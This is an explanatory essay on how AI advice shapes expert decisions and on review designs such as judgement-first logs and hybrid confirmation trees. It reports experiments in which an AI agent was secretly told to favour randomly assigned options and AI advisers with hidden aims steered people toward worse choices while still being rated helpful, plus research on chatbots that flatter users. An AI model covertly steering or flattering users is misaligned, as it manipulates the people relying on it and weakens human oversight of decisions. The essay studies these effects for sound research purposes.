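Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, used this method in a trial at Anthropic with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. Each participant spent about an hour working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service raised productivity, then recommend either offering it to every farm or ending it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 per cent, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial.

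The analysis required four judgement calls before the recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
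| Which farms to cover | All members | Only those enrolled in the service |
| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Offer it to every farm |

These choices can determine the recommendation even when the arithmetic is correct. Suppose the service raises crop yield by 6 per cent and costs by 5 per cent, both per hectare. An analyst who measures yield per hectare finds a gain well above the board's threshold, while one who measures yield per unit of cost finds a gain of about 1 per cent and would probably recommend ending the service.

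For each participant and each decision, a coin flip set the agent's lean, the option it would favour. The agent was told its lean in instructions hidden from participants. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article about the trial, the same instructions required the agent to stay honest, leave the data unchanged and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. No participant guessed that the agent had been assigned a position.

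On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86 per cent of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues had registered four effects to estimate:

| What the agent's lean changed | Effect (percentage points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | 72 | below 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy at odds with one's own estimate | 23 | 0.110 |
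| Switching away from a side already taken | 53 | below 0.001 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the lean had no effect, and researchers conventionally call a result significant when it is below 0.05. The 17-point effect on the recommendation has a p-value of 0.069, so it is not significant by that convention. The 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly −1 to 35 points, so the agent may have had little direct effect on the recommendation or quite a large one. A trial with 50 participants making one recommendation each could not give a much more precise estimate.

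The agent influenced the analysts' final recommendation through their earlier choices. By the time they made the recommendation, they had an estimate to compare with a threshold, and the estimate depended on four choices that had mostly matched the agent's advice. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82 per cent of the recommendations from the coin flips for those four choices alone, compared with 61 per cent from always guessing the more common recommendation. An organisation that tested its analysts only on the final decision could therefore find a small flip rate and miss most of the agent's influence.

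The 53-point effect concerns participants who had already taken a side. KIberblick reports that 60 per cent of them switched when the agent disagreed, which implies that about 7 per cent switched when it agreed. Chance determined whether the agent agreed, so the comparison is fair even if the people who took a side early were unusually confident. However, it probably uses only a minority of the 200 analytical decisions, because in 77 per cent of them the agent stated its position before the participant had taken one.

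Many participants probably had no view at that point. In 39 per cent of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives, and the agent seldom explained why a competent analyst might choose differently. Their problem differs from that of Carla, the radiologist who answers first and then defers to the AI, because they may never have formed a judgement of their own.

### Persuasion or deference

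An analyst does nothing wrong by accepting a good argument for measuring yield per hectare after checking it. If the coin had landed the other way, the same analyst might have heard an equally good argument for yield per unit of cost and accepted that. Someone who approves whatever the agent suggests without reading it would produce the same data. The flip rate counts both, and Herdağdelen and colleagues don't claim to distinguish between them.

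Presenting the best case for each option should lower the flip rate if analysts are following good arguments but only ever hear one side, but it would make little difference if they are approving whatever comes first. An experiment could test which is happening by randomly giving some analysts an agent that argues for both options and then recommends one by coin flip.

In either case the choice wasn't independent of the AI. A coin flip decided most of the analysis, and the cooperative received the result as an expert's conclusion. Some analysts may have thought the options were equally good and been happy to take either, which is reasonable for one decision. But the four leans predicted the recommendation well, so taken together these choices weren't trivial.

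The size of the effect might not carry over to other work. Participants did a single task with synthetic data, and they knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. IT之家 reports that experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect, but with 50 participants, only a large difference would have shown up.

The researchers also instructed the agent to argue for one side, which made its leans stronger than they might otherwise have been. The trial therefore measures what happens when an agent has a definite preference, not how often agents have one. However, an agent without such instructions picked the same five options in 91 per cent of runs.

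Herdağdelen and colleagues also registered their plan late, when 17 participants had already begun. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing which one gives the most striking result. The delay hardly affects the 72-point result, which is too large to come from a convenient choice of method. It is a better reason for caution about the effect on the final recommendation, where another reasonable analysis might have moved the p-value across 0.05.

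Professionals don't always defer to AI this much. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) reports an experiment with 372 Danish general practitioners in which an AI diagnosis changed the doctors' assessment of a patient's risk of urinary tract infection less than an equivalent rapid test did. The doctors had a familiar test to compare the AI with and long practice in judging the risk themselves, whereas the analysts had an hour to work on an unfamiliar subject, with an agent that was also doing the work.

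### What people say about their own independence

After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 per cent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Analysts who had followed the agent on every decision were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

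These figures don't show that the analysts were hiding anything or were unaware of the agent's influence. They had been asked to justify their choices, and an analyst explaining why yield per hectare is the right measure will naturally talk about farms. The repeated arguments are also weaker evidence than they seem, because there may be only a few good reasons to choose either measure, and someone working alone could have found the same ones. The explanations are misleading because a reader of the analysts' reports would have found a sensible reason for each choice but no sign that most of the choices would have been different had the coin landed the other way.

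Experts misjudged what had influenced them long before they had AI advisers. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents visit a house in Arizona and estimate its value. The agents received thick packets of information that were identical except for the listing price and figures that depended on it. Those who saw a price of $65,900 valued the house at about $67,800 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at about $75,200. The $18,000 difference in listing price thus moved their valuations by about $7,400, or 41 per cent as much. This percentage is the equivalent of a flip rate for numerical decisions.

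Students with no experience of the trade moved by 48 per cent, not much more than the professionals, but were more willing to admit that the listing price had affected them. A listing price, unlike a number on a wheel of fortune, is normally evidence of a house's value, so it was sensible to pay some attention to it. The agents' mistake was in their account of how they had reached the valuation.

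A reviewer's written reasons show an auditor that the reviewer can make a case for the decision, but not where that case came from. A signed statement of independent judgement or a questionnaire about reliance on the AI doesn't show this either. Turner, a data scientist, suggests a more demanding standard, that whoever signs an analysis should be able to explain how its conclusions might change under the alternatives. An auditor could ask for that explanation, and a reviewer who couldn't give one probably hadn't considered the alternatives. But a good explanation wouldn't prove much if the reviewer could also get it from the AI.

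Asking people whether the AI helped them is no better. Sabour, Liu and colleagues tested this using AI advisers with a hidden aim, in an experiment published in PNAS in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the design. The 233 participants considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each decision had four options, one designed to be the best and three to be worse. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

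One adviser was neutral. Another had hidden instructions under which it earned 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular bad option, 50 for either of the other bad options and none for the best option. A third had the same aim and a set of established persuasion techniques.

The two misaligned advisers multiplied the odds that a participant would prefer an inferior option by roughly five to eight. From a hypothetical baseline of 20 per cent, multiplying the odds by five would raise the share of people preferring an inferior option to about 56 per cent. The largest shifts were 38 percentage points in the financial decisions and 20 in the emotional ones. The persuasion techniques did not reliably add to the effect, so an auditor who searched the conversations for manipulative language could miss an adviser that was just as effective without it.

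| Share who called the adviser helpful | Neutral adviser | The two misaligned advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Financial decisions | 97.5% | 86.8% and 78.9% |
| Emotional decisions | 87.2% | 86.5% and 75.6% |

The ratings did fall somewhat, and some participants said, unprompted, that the adviser might have had an ulterior motive. But the drop is visible only in comparison with the neutral adviser. A hospital that surveyed its staff about its only AI tool and learned that 87 per cent found it helpful would have no such comparison.

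Sabour's participants gave their preferences about imaginary choices, and no one asked them to check the advice for someone else. A professional reviewer might be more suspicious. But the advisers in this experiment pushed options that were worse by design, which should be easier to resist than one of two defensible choices. *KI beeinflusst Auswahl von Aktienfonds*, an inFranken.de article, describes a larger experiment from Bayreuth in which 3,700 people chose between investment funds. The AI could lead them to the worse fund as well as help them.

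A tool that flatters reviewers could raise both their confidence and their satisfaction, so high ratings may even favour the wrong kind of adviser. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) summarises research on chatbots that agree too readily with people who describe a personal conflict. Users became more convinced that they were right, and they preferred the chatbots that agreed with them.

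### Analyses done without AI

The Anthropic study also compared analyses done with and without AI. IT之家 reports that 55 per cent of those done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it.

The comparison between analysts with and without an agent wasn't randomised, because the coin flips decided only what the agent favoured, and all 50 participants in the trial had one. The analysts who worked without an agent may have differed from them in skill, effort or how recently they had written code, and any of these could account for part of the gap. The gap is large, at 49 points, and an agent that writes competent code plausibly prevents many mistakes, but this comparison can't show how many.

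*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), published the same month, reports a different result. Its 20 participants, all professionals, used the same AI agent for a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and finished less as a result. Participants chose how much to delegate, so this isn't a randomised comparison either, and weaker analysts may have delegated more.

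Both results could be true. An agent may make fewer mistakes than an analyst working alone, and an analyst who delegates everything may still miss the mistakes the agent makes. Neither result bears on the judgement calls, because an analysis can be free of errors even when a coin flip determined its conclusion. An organisation that banned the AI to protect its analysts' independence might get more of their own judgement but also more broken code. Herdağdelen and colleagues instead propose changing the agent so that it presents the strongest case for each option or asks for the analyst's view before giving its own.

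## Having the reviewer decide before seeing the advice

An AI system that asks for the reviewer's view before giving its own makes the procedure test part of everyday work. It also records the reviewer's unaided judgement in every case, which an auditor would otherwise have to collect separately. Whether this improves decisions is less certain, and seems to depend on how much reviewers trust their own first answers.

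### The procedure and its log

A judgement-first review has three steps:

1. The reviewer studies the case without the AI's output, then records a decision, the grounds for it and a confidence rating.
2. The software locks that entry and reveals the advice.
3. The reviewer keeps or changes the decision, and the software saves the final answer, a new confidence rating and the reason for any change.

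Laboratory studies often don't ask participants to give reasons for their initial decision. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants made a yes-or-no prediction about a person, rated their confidence from 1 to 7, read the AI's prediction and explanation, and answered again. In real work, reasons are useful because a radiologist who correctly describes the suspicious area has probably looked at the image, whereas anyone can click "recall" without looking.

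Lehner and Yeo's invented example of 1,000 patients gives an idea of what an auditor could learn. If we treat the clinicians' unaided decisions as their first answers, the log would look like this:

| First answer, then final answer | 200 patients with cancer | 800 patients without |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, recall | 135 | 90 |
| No recall, recall | 25 | 70 |
| Recall, no recall | 10 | 90 |
| No recall, no recall | 30 | 550 |

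The clinicians changed 195 answers, 115 for the better and 80 for the worse. With the log, the hospital can look up the ten patients whose cancer a clinician recognised and then dismissed. The hospital can sort changes into better and worse only once it knows who had cancer, which may take years. For judgement calls with no right answer, it can use the log to see only how people changed their answers.

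Anna's and David's log entries still look the same when the AI agrees with their first answer. The log also doesn't show whether a clinician who changed their answer was persuaded or simply deferred to the AI.

Keeping such a log also affects who gets blamed. Lehner and Yeo note that hospitals investigate missed cancers but rarely ask how a doctor found one. In their example, someone identifies 80 per cent of the misses the AI caused but only 1 per cent of the cancers found because of it, so the tool looks not worth using to the hospital even though patients do better. A log would record both kinds of case. But it would also show when a doctor abandoned a correct answer, which could be damaging in a malpractice suit and might make doctors reluctant to change their minds.

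### Older versions in forensics and mammography

Forensic examiners face a similar problem. A fingerprint from a crime scene is often smudged, and an examiner who has already seen the suspect's clear print may read its details into the smudge. Itiel Dror and colleagues proposed linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner analyses and documents the crime-scene trace before seeing the suspect's sample. The examiner may revise the analysis afterwards but must record the change. This protects the description of the evidence, as well as the verdict, from this bias. A radiologist would similarly describe the image before seeing the AI's mark, rather than just answering "recall" or "no recall".

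Early mammography software worked in a similar order. As a "second reader", it showed its marks only after the radiologist had read the images. The radiologist then looked again at the marked areas, but wasn't supposed to dismiss a finding just because the software hadn't marked it, so the advice could add findings but not remove them. This guards against the false reassurance that may have misled the skilled readers in the British mammography study. In Lehner and Yeo's example, such a rule would have kept the ten cancers from being dismissed, but it would also have led to 90 more unnecessary recalls.

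### Experiments in which a pause helped

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing, which means making people stop and think when they make a decision. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some designs showed its suggestion immediately. The forcing designs made participants answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button if they wanted to see it.

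| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of AI errors that participants corrected, although they still did much worse on the meals the AI got wrong than people with no AI. It didn't improve their results overall, because they also used less of the good advice. The AI was right about three quarters of the meals, and the figures imply that participants chose the right ingredient in roughly 67 per cent of those meals with forcing and 72 per cent without it.

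The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly. The benefit may therefore have come not from recording an answer but from having time to think, which the 30-second delay also gave participants. An organisation might get the same benefit from a delay alone, but it would have no log of what reviewers decided before seeing the advice.

Columbia DBMI reports that physicians also deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own judgement, and that deference was particularly strong when they saw explanations first.

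### Radiologists who hardly ever changed their minds

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested how the timing of AI advice affects specialists doing a familiar task. They asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image, and eight saw it only after giving their own answers.

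A red triangle appeared beside any finding that the AI rated at 60 per cent confidence or more. Findings just below and just above that threshold should look much alike, so a sharp jump in how often radiologists reported them suggests that the triangle influenced them. Radiologists who saw the AI's advice first reported 20 per cent of findings just below the threshold and 48 per cent of those just above it. Among those who answered first, the share rose from 25 to 40 per cent. This second group rarely changed an answer, so most of its 15-point rise probably reflects real differences between the findings. The triangle's effect on the first group may therefore have been nearer 13 points than 28.

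The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, about one in 20 of those that conflicted with the AI. On findings where experts usually agree, they were right slightly more often than the other group when the AI was wrong (66 per cent compared with 62), but slightly less often when it was right (94 per cent compared with 96).

Overall accuracy was 90 per cent for those who answered first and 91 per cent for those who saw the AI first, which isn't a significant difference. Accuracy is also a poor measure here, because only 7 per cent of the possible findings were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing would have scored 93 per cent. The share of findings missed is a more useful comparison. Both groups missed about one in six of the findings that were present, as did the AI alone.

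Answering first preserved these radiologists' independence, but mainly because they made little use of the AI. They also rated it as less useful. If an organisation buys a tool because it is more accurate than its staff, this procedure could remove much of that benefit.

### Doctors who gave up correct answers

The heart-sound trial that Bihorac mentions tested whether answering first protects doctors when an AI malfunctions. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) describe the 48 participants as physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 heart-sound recordings as normal or abnormal. Participants were randomly assigned to see the AI's answer before or after giving their own.

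Schlicker and colleagues told all participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. It was then right about nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed a picture of the sound wave from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

Participants' average accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Answering first made no significant difference overall. In the last block, those who answered first were right 52 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the AI first. Because there were only two possible answers and the AI was always wrong, the group that answered first ended up agreeing with it in nearly half of those cases.

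With 24 people in each group, the 12.5-point difference between the groups in the last block has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 14 points, so it isn't strong evidence that answering first does harm. It does count against any large benefit in that block, where an organisation would most want one.

The accuracy of participants' first answers did not decline significantly over the four blocks. This makes the result more worrying, because the participants could still do the task and gave up correct answers after seeing wrong advice. Their confidence in their first answers fell anyway. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 per cent led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 participants reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly about changes.

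Real tools seldom go from 90 per cent accuracy to zero within 40 cases, and the mismatched pictures make the results in the last block hard to explain. But a sudden, obvious failure should be easier to notice than a slow one. A hospital that relied on its doctors' first answers to protect patients from a failing AI would not have got the protection it expected. But it could have noticed the failure from the log, where disagreements between the first answers and the AI would have risen sharply.

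### Why the same procedure can have opposite effects

The veterinary radiologists kept almost every answer, while the participants in the heart-sound trial abandoned too many of theirs. The radiologists were specialists with a median of nine years' experience. The trial participants were mostly students and junior doctors, who rated their stethoscope skills at 3 out of 5 on average. This difference in confidence is a plausible explanation, although Schlicker and colleagues found that experience did not affect their results.

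In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), confidence also predicted who would change their mind. The 27 participants solved visual puzzles alone, then saw an AI's answer, then an explanation. Each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, reduced the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer by about 42 per cent. Keeping a confident answer is sensible if such answers are usually right, but if they aren't, recording an answer first may anchor people on their own mistake instead of the AI's.

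The participants' accuracy rose from 37 per cent to 50 per cent when they saw the AI's answers. They had been told that the AI was right about 76 per cent of the time, so they must have kept many of their own wrong answers. Other research on advice has also found that people are reluctant to change their answers. The explanations made the participants more confident but no more accurate. Because everyone answered before seeing the AI's answers, the experiment can't show whether they would have accepted more of the correct ones if they had seen them at the start.

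Many of the analysts in Anthropic's trial abandoned a stated position when the agent disagreed, so recording a reviewer's first answer can't guarantee that the final one is independent.

The procedure may also take longer. It added no clear delay for the veterinary radiologists, but one extra minute for each of a hiring manager's 800 applications would add more than 13 hours. Reviewers under time pressure may enter anything as their first answer and then copy the AI. The form can make this easier. In the veterinary study, every finding was set to "no" by default, so an untouched form looked the same as a careful judgement that the dog was healthy.

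An auditor can detect empty first answers by scoring them against the ground truth. If a radiologist's first answers are much worse than their results in a supervised unaided test, the radiologist probably isn't trying. But if managers judge reviewers by their first answers, reviewers may defend those answers to avoid looking incompetent. It would be safer to use the scores to check the procedure than to rank people.

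### A second opinion that copies the first

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared showing doctors the analysis of an AI that worked well before and after they gave their own answers. Seventy American doctors diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4 designed for collaboration. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85 per cent. Those who answered first scored 75 per cent on their own and 82 per cent after seeing the analysis. The difference between the two groups' final scores was not significant. However, on the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

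The AI's analysis also made some answers worse. In the log for the doctors who answered first, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctors saw the analysis, and fell in 12.

Having doctors answer first created another problem, because they pasted their answers into the same conversation the AI used to give its opinion. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently, but it still seemed to follow the doctors' answers. In a sample of cases, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. A doctor might take this agreement as confirmation when the AI was partly repeating the doctor's own view. The software can prevent this by generating and locking the AI's answer before the AI receives the doctor's.

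### Evidence or critique without a recommendation

Another approach is to withhold the AI's conclusion altogether. Koon (2025), in *A Beautiful Mind*, argues for "pre-conclusive" tools, which help people weigh evidence and leave the conclusion to them. Koon draws on Miller's criticism of systems that "recommend and defend", giving an answer and then explaining why it is right. Koon proposes these tools for decisions with incomplete information, conflicting goals or human factors that a model can't capture, but doesn't test the proposal.

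Tian, Amin and Yin (2026), in *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making*, tested two versions of the idea. They asked 402 people to judge whether houses had sold for a low, medium or high price. Everyone gave a first answer and selected the facts that supported it. Apart from a group without AI, participants then received one of three kinds of help:

- a recommendation with an explanation;
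- evidence for and against each price category, without a recommendation;
- a critique of their own reasoning, which might ask how their confidence would change if they considered a fact they had left out.

Participants whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer 41 per cent of the time after seeing its recommendation and 39 per cent of the time after seeing only evidence. The evidence came from the same model, so withholding the recommendation did little to reduce the model's influence. An organisation can't assume that reviewers are independent just because they aren't shown a recommendation.

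The critique had a larger effect. Participants switched to the AI's answer only 24 per cent of the time. Their final answers matched the AI's in 54 per cent of the cases where the AI was wrong, compared with 67 per cent for those who received recommendations. But they also failed to match the AI's answer in 28 per cent of the cases where it was right, compared with 20 per cent for the recommendation group.

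The AI was right about eight of the ten houses that each person judged with its help. The critique therefore led each person to match, on average, about 0.25 fewer of the AI's wrong answers but also about 0.63 fewer of its right ones. On these figures, the critique would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did at least two and a half times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could be true of a dangerous drug dose, but probably not of a house price. The critique also took more effort, and 75 of the 102 participants who gave a usable opinion said they would have preferred a plain recommendation.

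Evidence may help more when reviewers can check it line by line. In another experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave people logic questions from the American law school admission test, with an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's written reasoning as well as its answers scored 72.5 per cent and corrected 47.5 per cent of its mistakes, compared with 48.5 per cent and 27.5 per cent for those who saw only the answers. They could compare each step of the argument with the question, which is harder to do with a highlighted patch on an image. Explanations brought no such gain on the visual puzzles.

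### Which decisions suit each design

| Design | Best supported for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Advice first | Decisions where the AI is accurate and its suggestions fill gaps in the reviewer's knowledge | Reviewers accept more of its mistakes |
| Judgement first | Decisions where reviewers are skilled and the organisation needs a record of their unaided judgement | Reviewers ignore good advice, or give up correct answers |
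| Evidence or critique without a recommendation | Decisions where reviewers can check the evidence and following bad advice is especially costly | More effort, and more correct answers missed |

The support for showing reviewers the advice first comes mainly from Everett's written cases, where the AI performed about as well as the doctors using it. Having reviewers decide first is better supported as a way to measure them than as a way to protect the people affected by their decisions. Giving reviewers evidence without a recommendation is an attractive idea for judgement calls, but the houses in Tian's experiment had known prices, so the experiment doesn't show how well this would work when there is no right answer.

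An organisation can vary the order between cases. A hospital could show the AI's advice first in most cases and ask for the reviewer's judgement first in a random tenth. This would take less time than asking for a judgement first in every case, and would still give auditors a steady supply of unaided judgements. Because the order would be random, the hospital could also compare final decisions under the two orders to find out which works better for its staff.

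## Using the human and the AI as two separate opinions

A reviewer who answers first still has to weigh the AI's answer against their own, and people often do this badly. An organisation can avoid the problem by never showing the reviewer the AI's answer. It collects the two answers separately, compares them and, if they differ, asks another person to decide. Medicine has used similar arrangements between humans for decades.

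### Second opinions between people

Many European breast screening programmes use double reading, in which two people read every mammogram. In some programmes the second reader works blind, without seeing what the first decided. When the readers disagree, some programmes recall the woman, while others have the two readers discuss the case or ask a third reader.

The results depend heavily on the rule for combining the readers' opinions. As an invented example, suppose that each reader finds 80 per cent of cancers and recalls 5 per cent of healthy women, and that their mistakes are unrelated. If either reader can recall a woman, the programme finds 96 per cent of cancers but recalls nearly 10 per cent of healthy women. If a third reader settles disagreements, it finds about 90 per cent of cancers and recalls 0.7 per cent of healthy women.

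Two readers rarely disagree about a mammogram, because most show nothing suspicious. In a trial of almost 1.2 million women at 46 English screening centres, Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) found that the two readers disagreed about roughly 3.5 per cent of the women.

Knowing the first reader's decision may anchor the second reader. Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) compared blind and informed double reading in a Dutch screening programme and found that blind reading detected a larger share of the women's cancers. A blind second reader has more opportunity to disagree, so there are also more cases to settle.

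In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues (2022) tested how an earlier opinion influences pathologists. They had 149 specialists diagnose skin samples, then diagnose the same samples again much later with an earlier diagnosis attached. The attached diagnosis was randomly chosen to be more or less severe than the specialist's own first answer. The specialists' second answers shifted towards the attached diagnosis in both cases. A second opinion may therefore be less independent if the patient sends the first one along.

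Combining separate opinions can still leave many mistakes. Elmore and colleagues (2016) simulated second opinions using breast biopsy diagnoses that 115 pathologists had made independently. A second opinion on every case, with a third where the first two differed, reduced the error rate from 24.7 to 18.1 per cent.

### When an AI takes one reader's place

ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, came close to treating an AI as a separate reader (Dembrower et al., 2023). Two radiologists and an AI each read the mammograms of 55,581 women. If any of the three found something suspicious, radiologists discussed the case and decided whether to recall the woman. Readings by one radiologist and the AI led to the detection of 261 cancers, compared with 250 for readings by two radiologists. The initial readings were separate, but the radiologists who settled disagreements could see the AI's finding and take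 it into account.

MASAI, a larger Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or AI-supported screening. The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each examination that scored 10, and one read each of the others. Radiologists in the AI group did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the double-reading group.

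Some of the extra cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them isn't enough to show that a programme works better. The trial's main results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, therefore concern interval cancers, which come to light between a clear screening and the next appointment. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 35 per cent fewer with AI support to 18 per cent more, so the trial rules out a large increase but doesn't establish a decrease. With AI support, screening found 80.5 per cent of the cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and it correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of healthy women in both groups.

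However, the AI's reading in MASAI was not a separate opinion, because the radiologists could see the risk score, and the software marked suspicious areas for them in the higher-risk examinations. For most women, only one radiologist read the examination, already knowing that the AI had found little risk. MASAI is good evidence for using an accurate AI to sort examinations and advise radiologists. It can't show what the radiologists would have found without the AI's advice, or whether two separate readings would have done better.

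### The hybrid confirmation tree, step by step

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a procedure that keeps the opinions apart, the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and the AI judges it without receiving the person's.
2. If the two answers agree, that answer is final.
3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without the AI's advice, and that person's answer is final.

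The AI, like the humans, has to give its opinion without seeing anyone else's. In Everett's trial, the AI tended to repeat the diagnoses that doctors had pasted into the conversation. An AI that did this would "agree" with the first person far too often if it saw their opinion.

Suppose the AI wrongly recommends sending home the patient whose mammogram the four invented radiologists read. Anna would normally follow that advice, but in the tree she never sees it, so she answers "recall" and the case goes to a second reader. David, as second reader, would call the patient back for tests, but Bruno would send her home. The procedure stops Anna from following the AI's wrong advice, but the outcome still depends on the second reader's ability.

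Let h be the accuracy of each human and a the accuracy of the AI, and assume that all their errors are independent. The tree reaches the right answer in three ways. The first human and the AI can both be right, or one of them can be right and the second human can side with that one:

accuracy = ha + h(1 − a)h + (1 − h)ah

With humans who are right 80 per cent of the time and an AI that is right 90 per cent of the time, 1,000 cases would turn out like this:

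| First human | AI | Cases | Second human needed | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 720 | No | 720 |
| Right | Wrong | 80 | Yes | 64 |
| Wrong | Right | 180 | Yes | 144 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | No | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 260 | 928 |

The tree is right in 92.8 per cent of cases, more often than either the humans or the AI alone, and needs a second human in 26 per cent. Three humans of the same ability, with the third settling disagreements between the first two, would be right in only 89.6 per cent and would need 2.32 human judgements per case instead of 1.26. The second human never reviews the 20 cases that both the first human and the AI got wrong.

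The formula equals h + h(1 − h)(2a − 1), which is greater than h whenever a is above one half. So if errors are independent, adding an AI to the tree improves on one person's work as long as the AI is right more than half the time. Improving on the AI's work is harder, and once the AI is accurate enough, the human check stops helping.

The tree also fits the standard of counterfactual independence unusually well. At least one person reaches each final answer without the AI. This is the first person if that person and the AI agree, and the second if they disagree. Nobody's judgement would have been different if the AI had given the opposite answer.

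But the AI can still change the outcome, which is how it helps. If both humans would give the same answer, the AI can't change it, because the second human would side with the first. If they would give different answers, the AI determines which one is used. Humans who are right 80 per cent of the time differ in 32 per cent of cases. An organisation can therefore gain from an AI that changes none of its reviewers' answers, even though an individual reviewer gains from AI advice only when it changes their answer.

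### Ten sets of recorded decisions

Berger and colleagues compared the tree with ordinary AI advice on ten existing datasets, which together contained 41,809 decisions by 1,229 people. In four of them, doctors diagnosed skin cancer or looked for growths in the bowel. In the other six, people did tasks such as spotting faked videos, judging whether a hotel review was genuine, or predicting whether an offender would be arrested again.

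Berger and colleagues applied the tree after people had made their decisions. For each case, they formed every possible pair of people who had judged it without AI and worked out what the tree would have decided. They then compared the results with the decisions people had made with the AI's advice.

The tree was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled gain was 4.45 points (95 per cent credible interval 3.73 to 5.27). Beer reviews were the only dataset where the gain was probably too small to matter.

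The tree was also more accurate than AI advice that came with an explanation in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. In those three, people were judging hotel reviews. The AI was right about 87 per cent of the time, but people without help were right only 51 per cent of the time, so they were practically guessing and couldn't usefully settle a disagreement.

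In five of the datasets, the same people had judged cases with and without AI, so Berger and colleagues could compare people of different ability. Being the first person in the tree raised accuracy more than AI advice did, by 8.0 points for the least accurate third of people and 1.9 points for the most accurate third. The second person's ability mattered even more. The least accurate third gained 17 points over AI advice when the second person came from the most accurate third, while the most accurate third lost 2.9 points when the second person came from the least accurate.

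Berger and colleagues therefore suggest that organisations save their best people for cases where the human and the AI disagree. In the worked example, raising the second person's accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent would raise the tree's accuracy from 92.8 to 95.4 per cent. A hospital could have junior doctors read every scan and a senior doctor read only those on which the junior doctor and the AI differ.

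This still takes a lot of the senior doctor's time. The tree needed a second person in 22 per cent of book-review cases and 49 per cent of hotel-review cases. Screening might need one far less often, given how rarely the English mammogram readers disagreed, but that depends on how often the AI flags healthy women.

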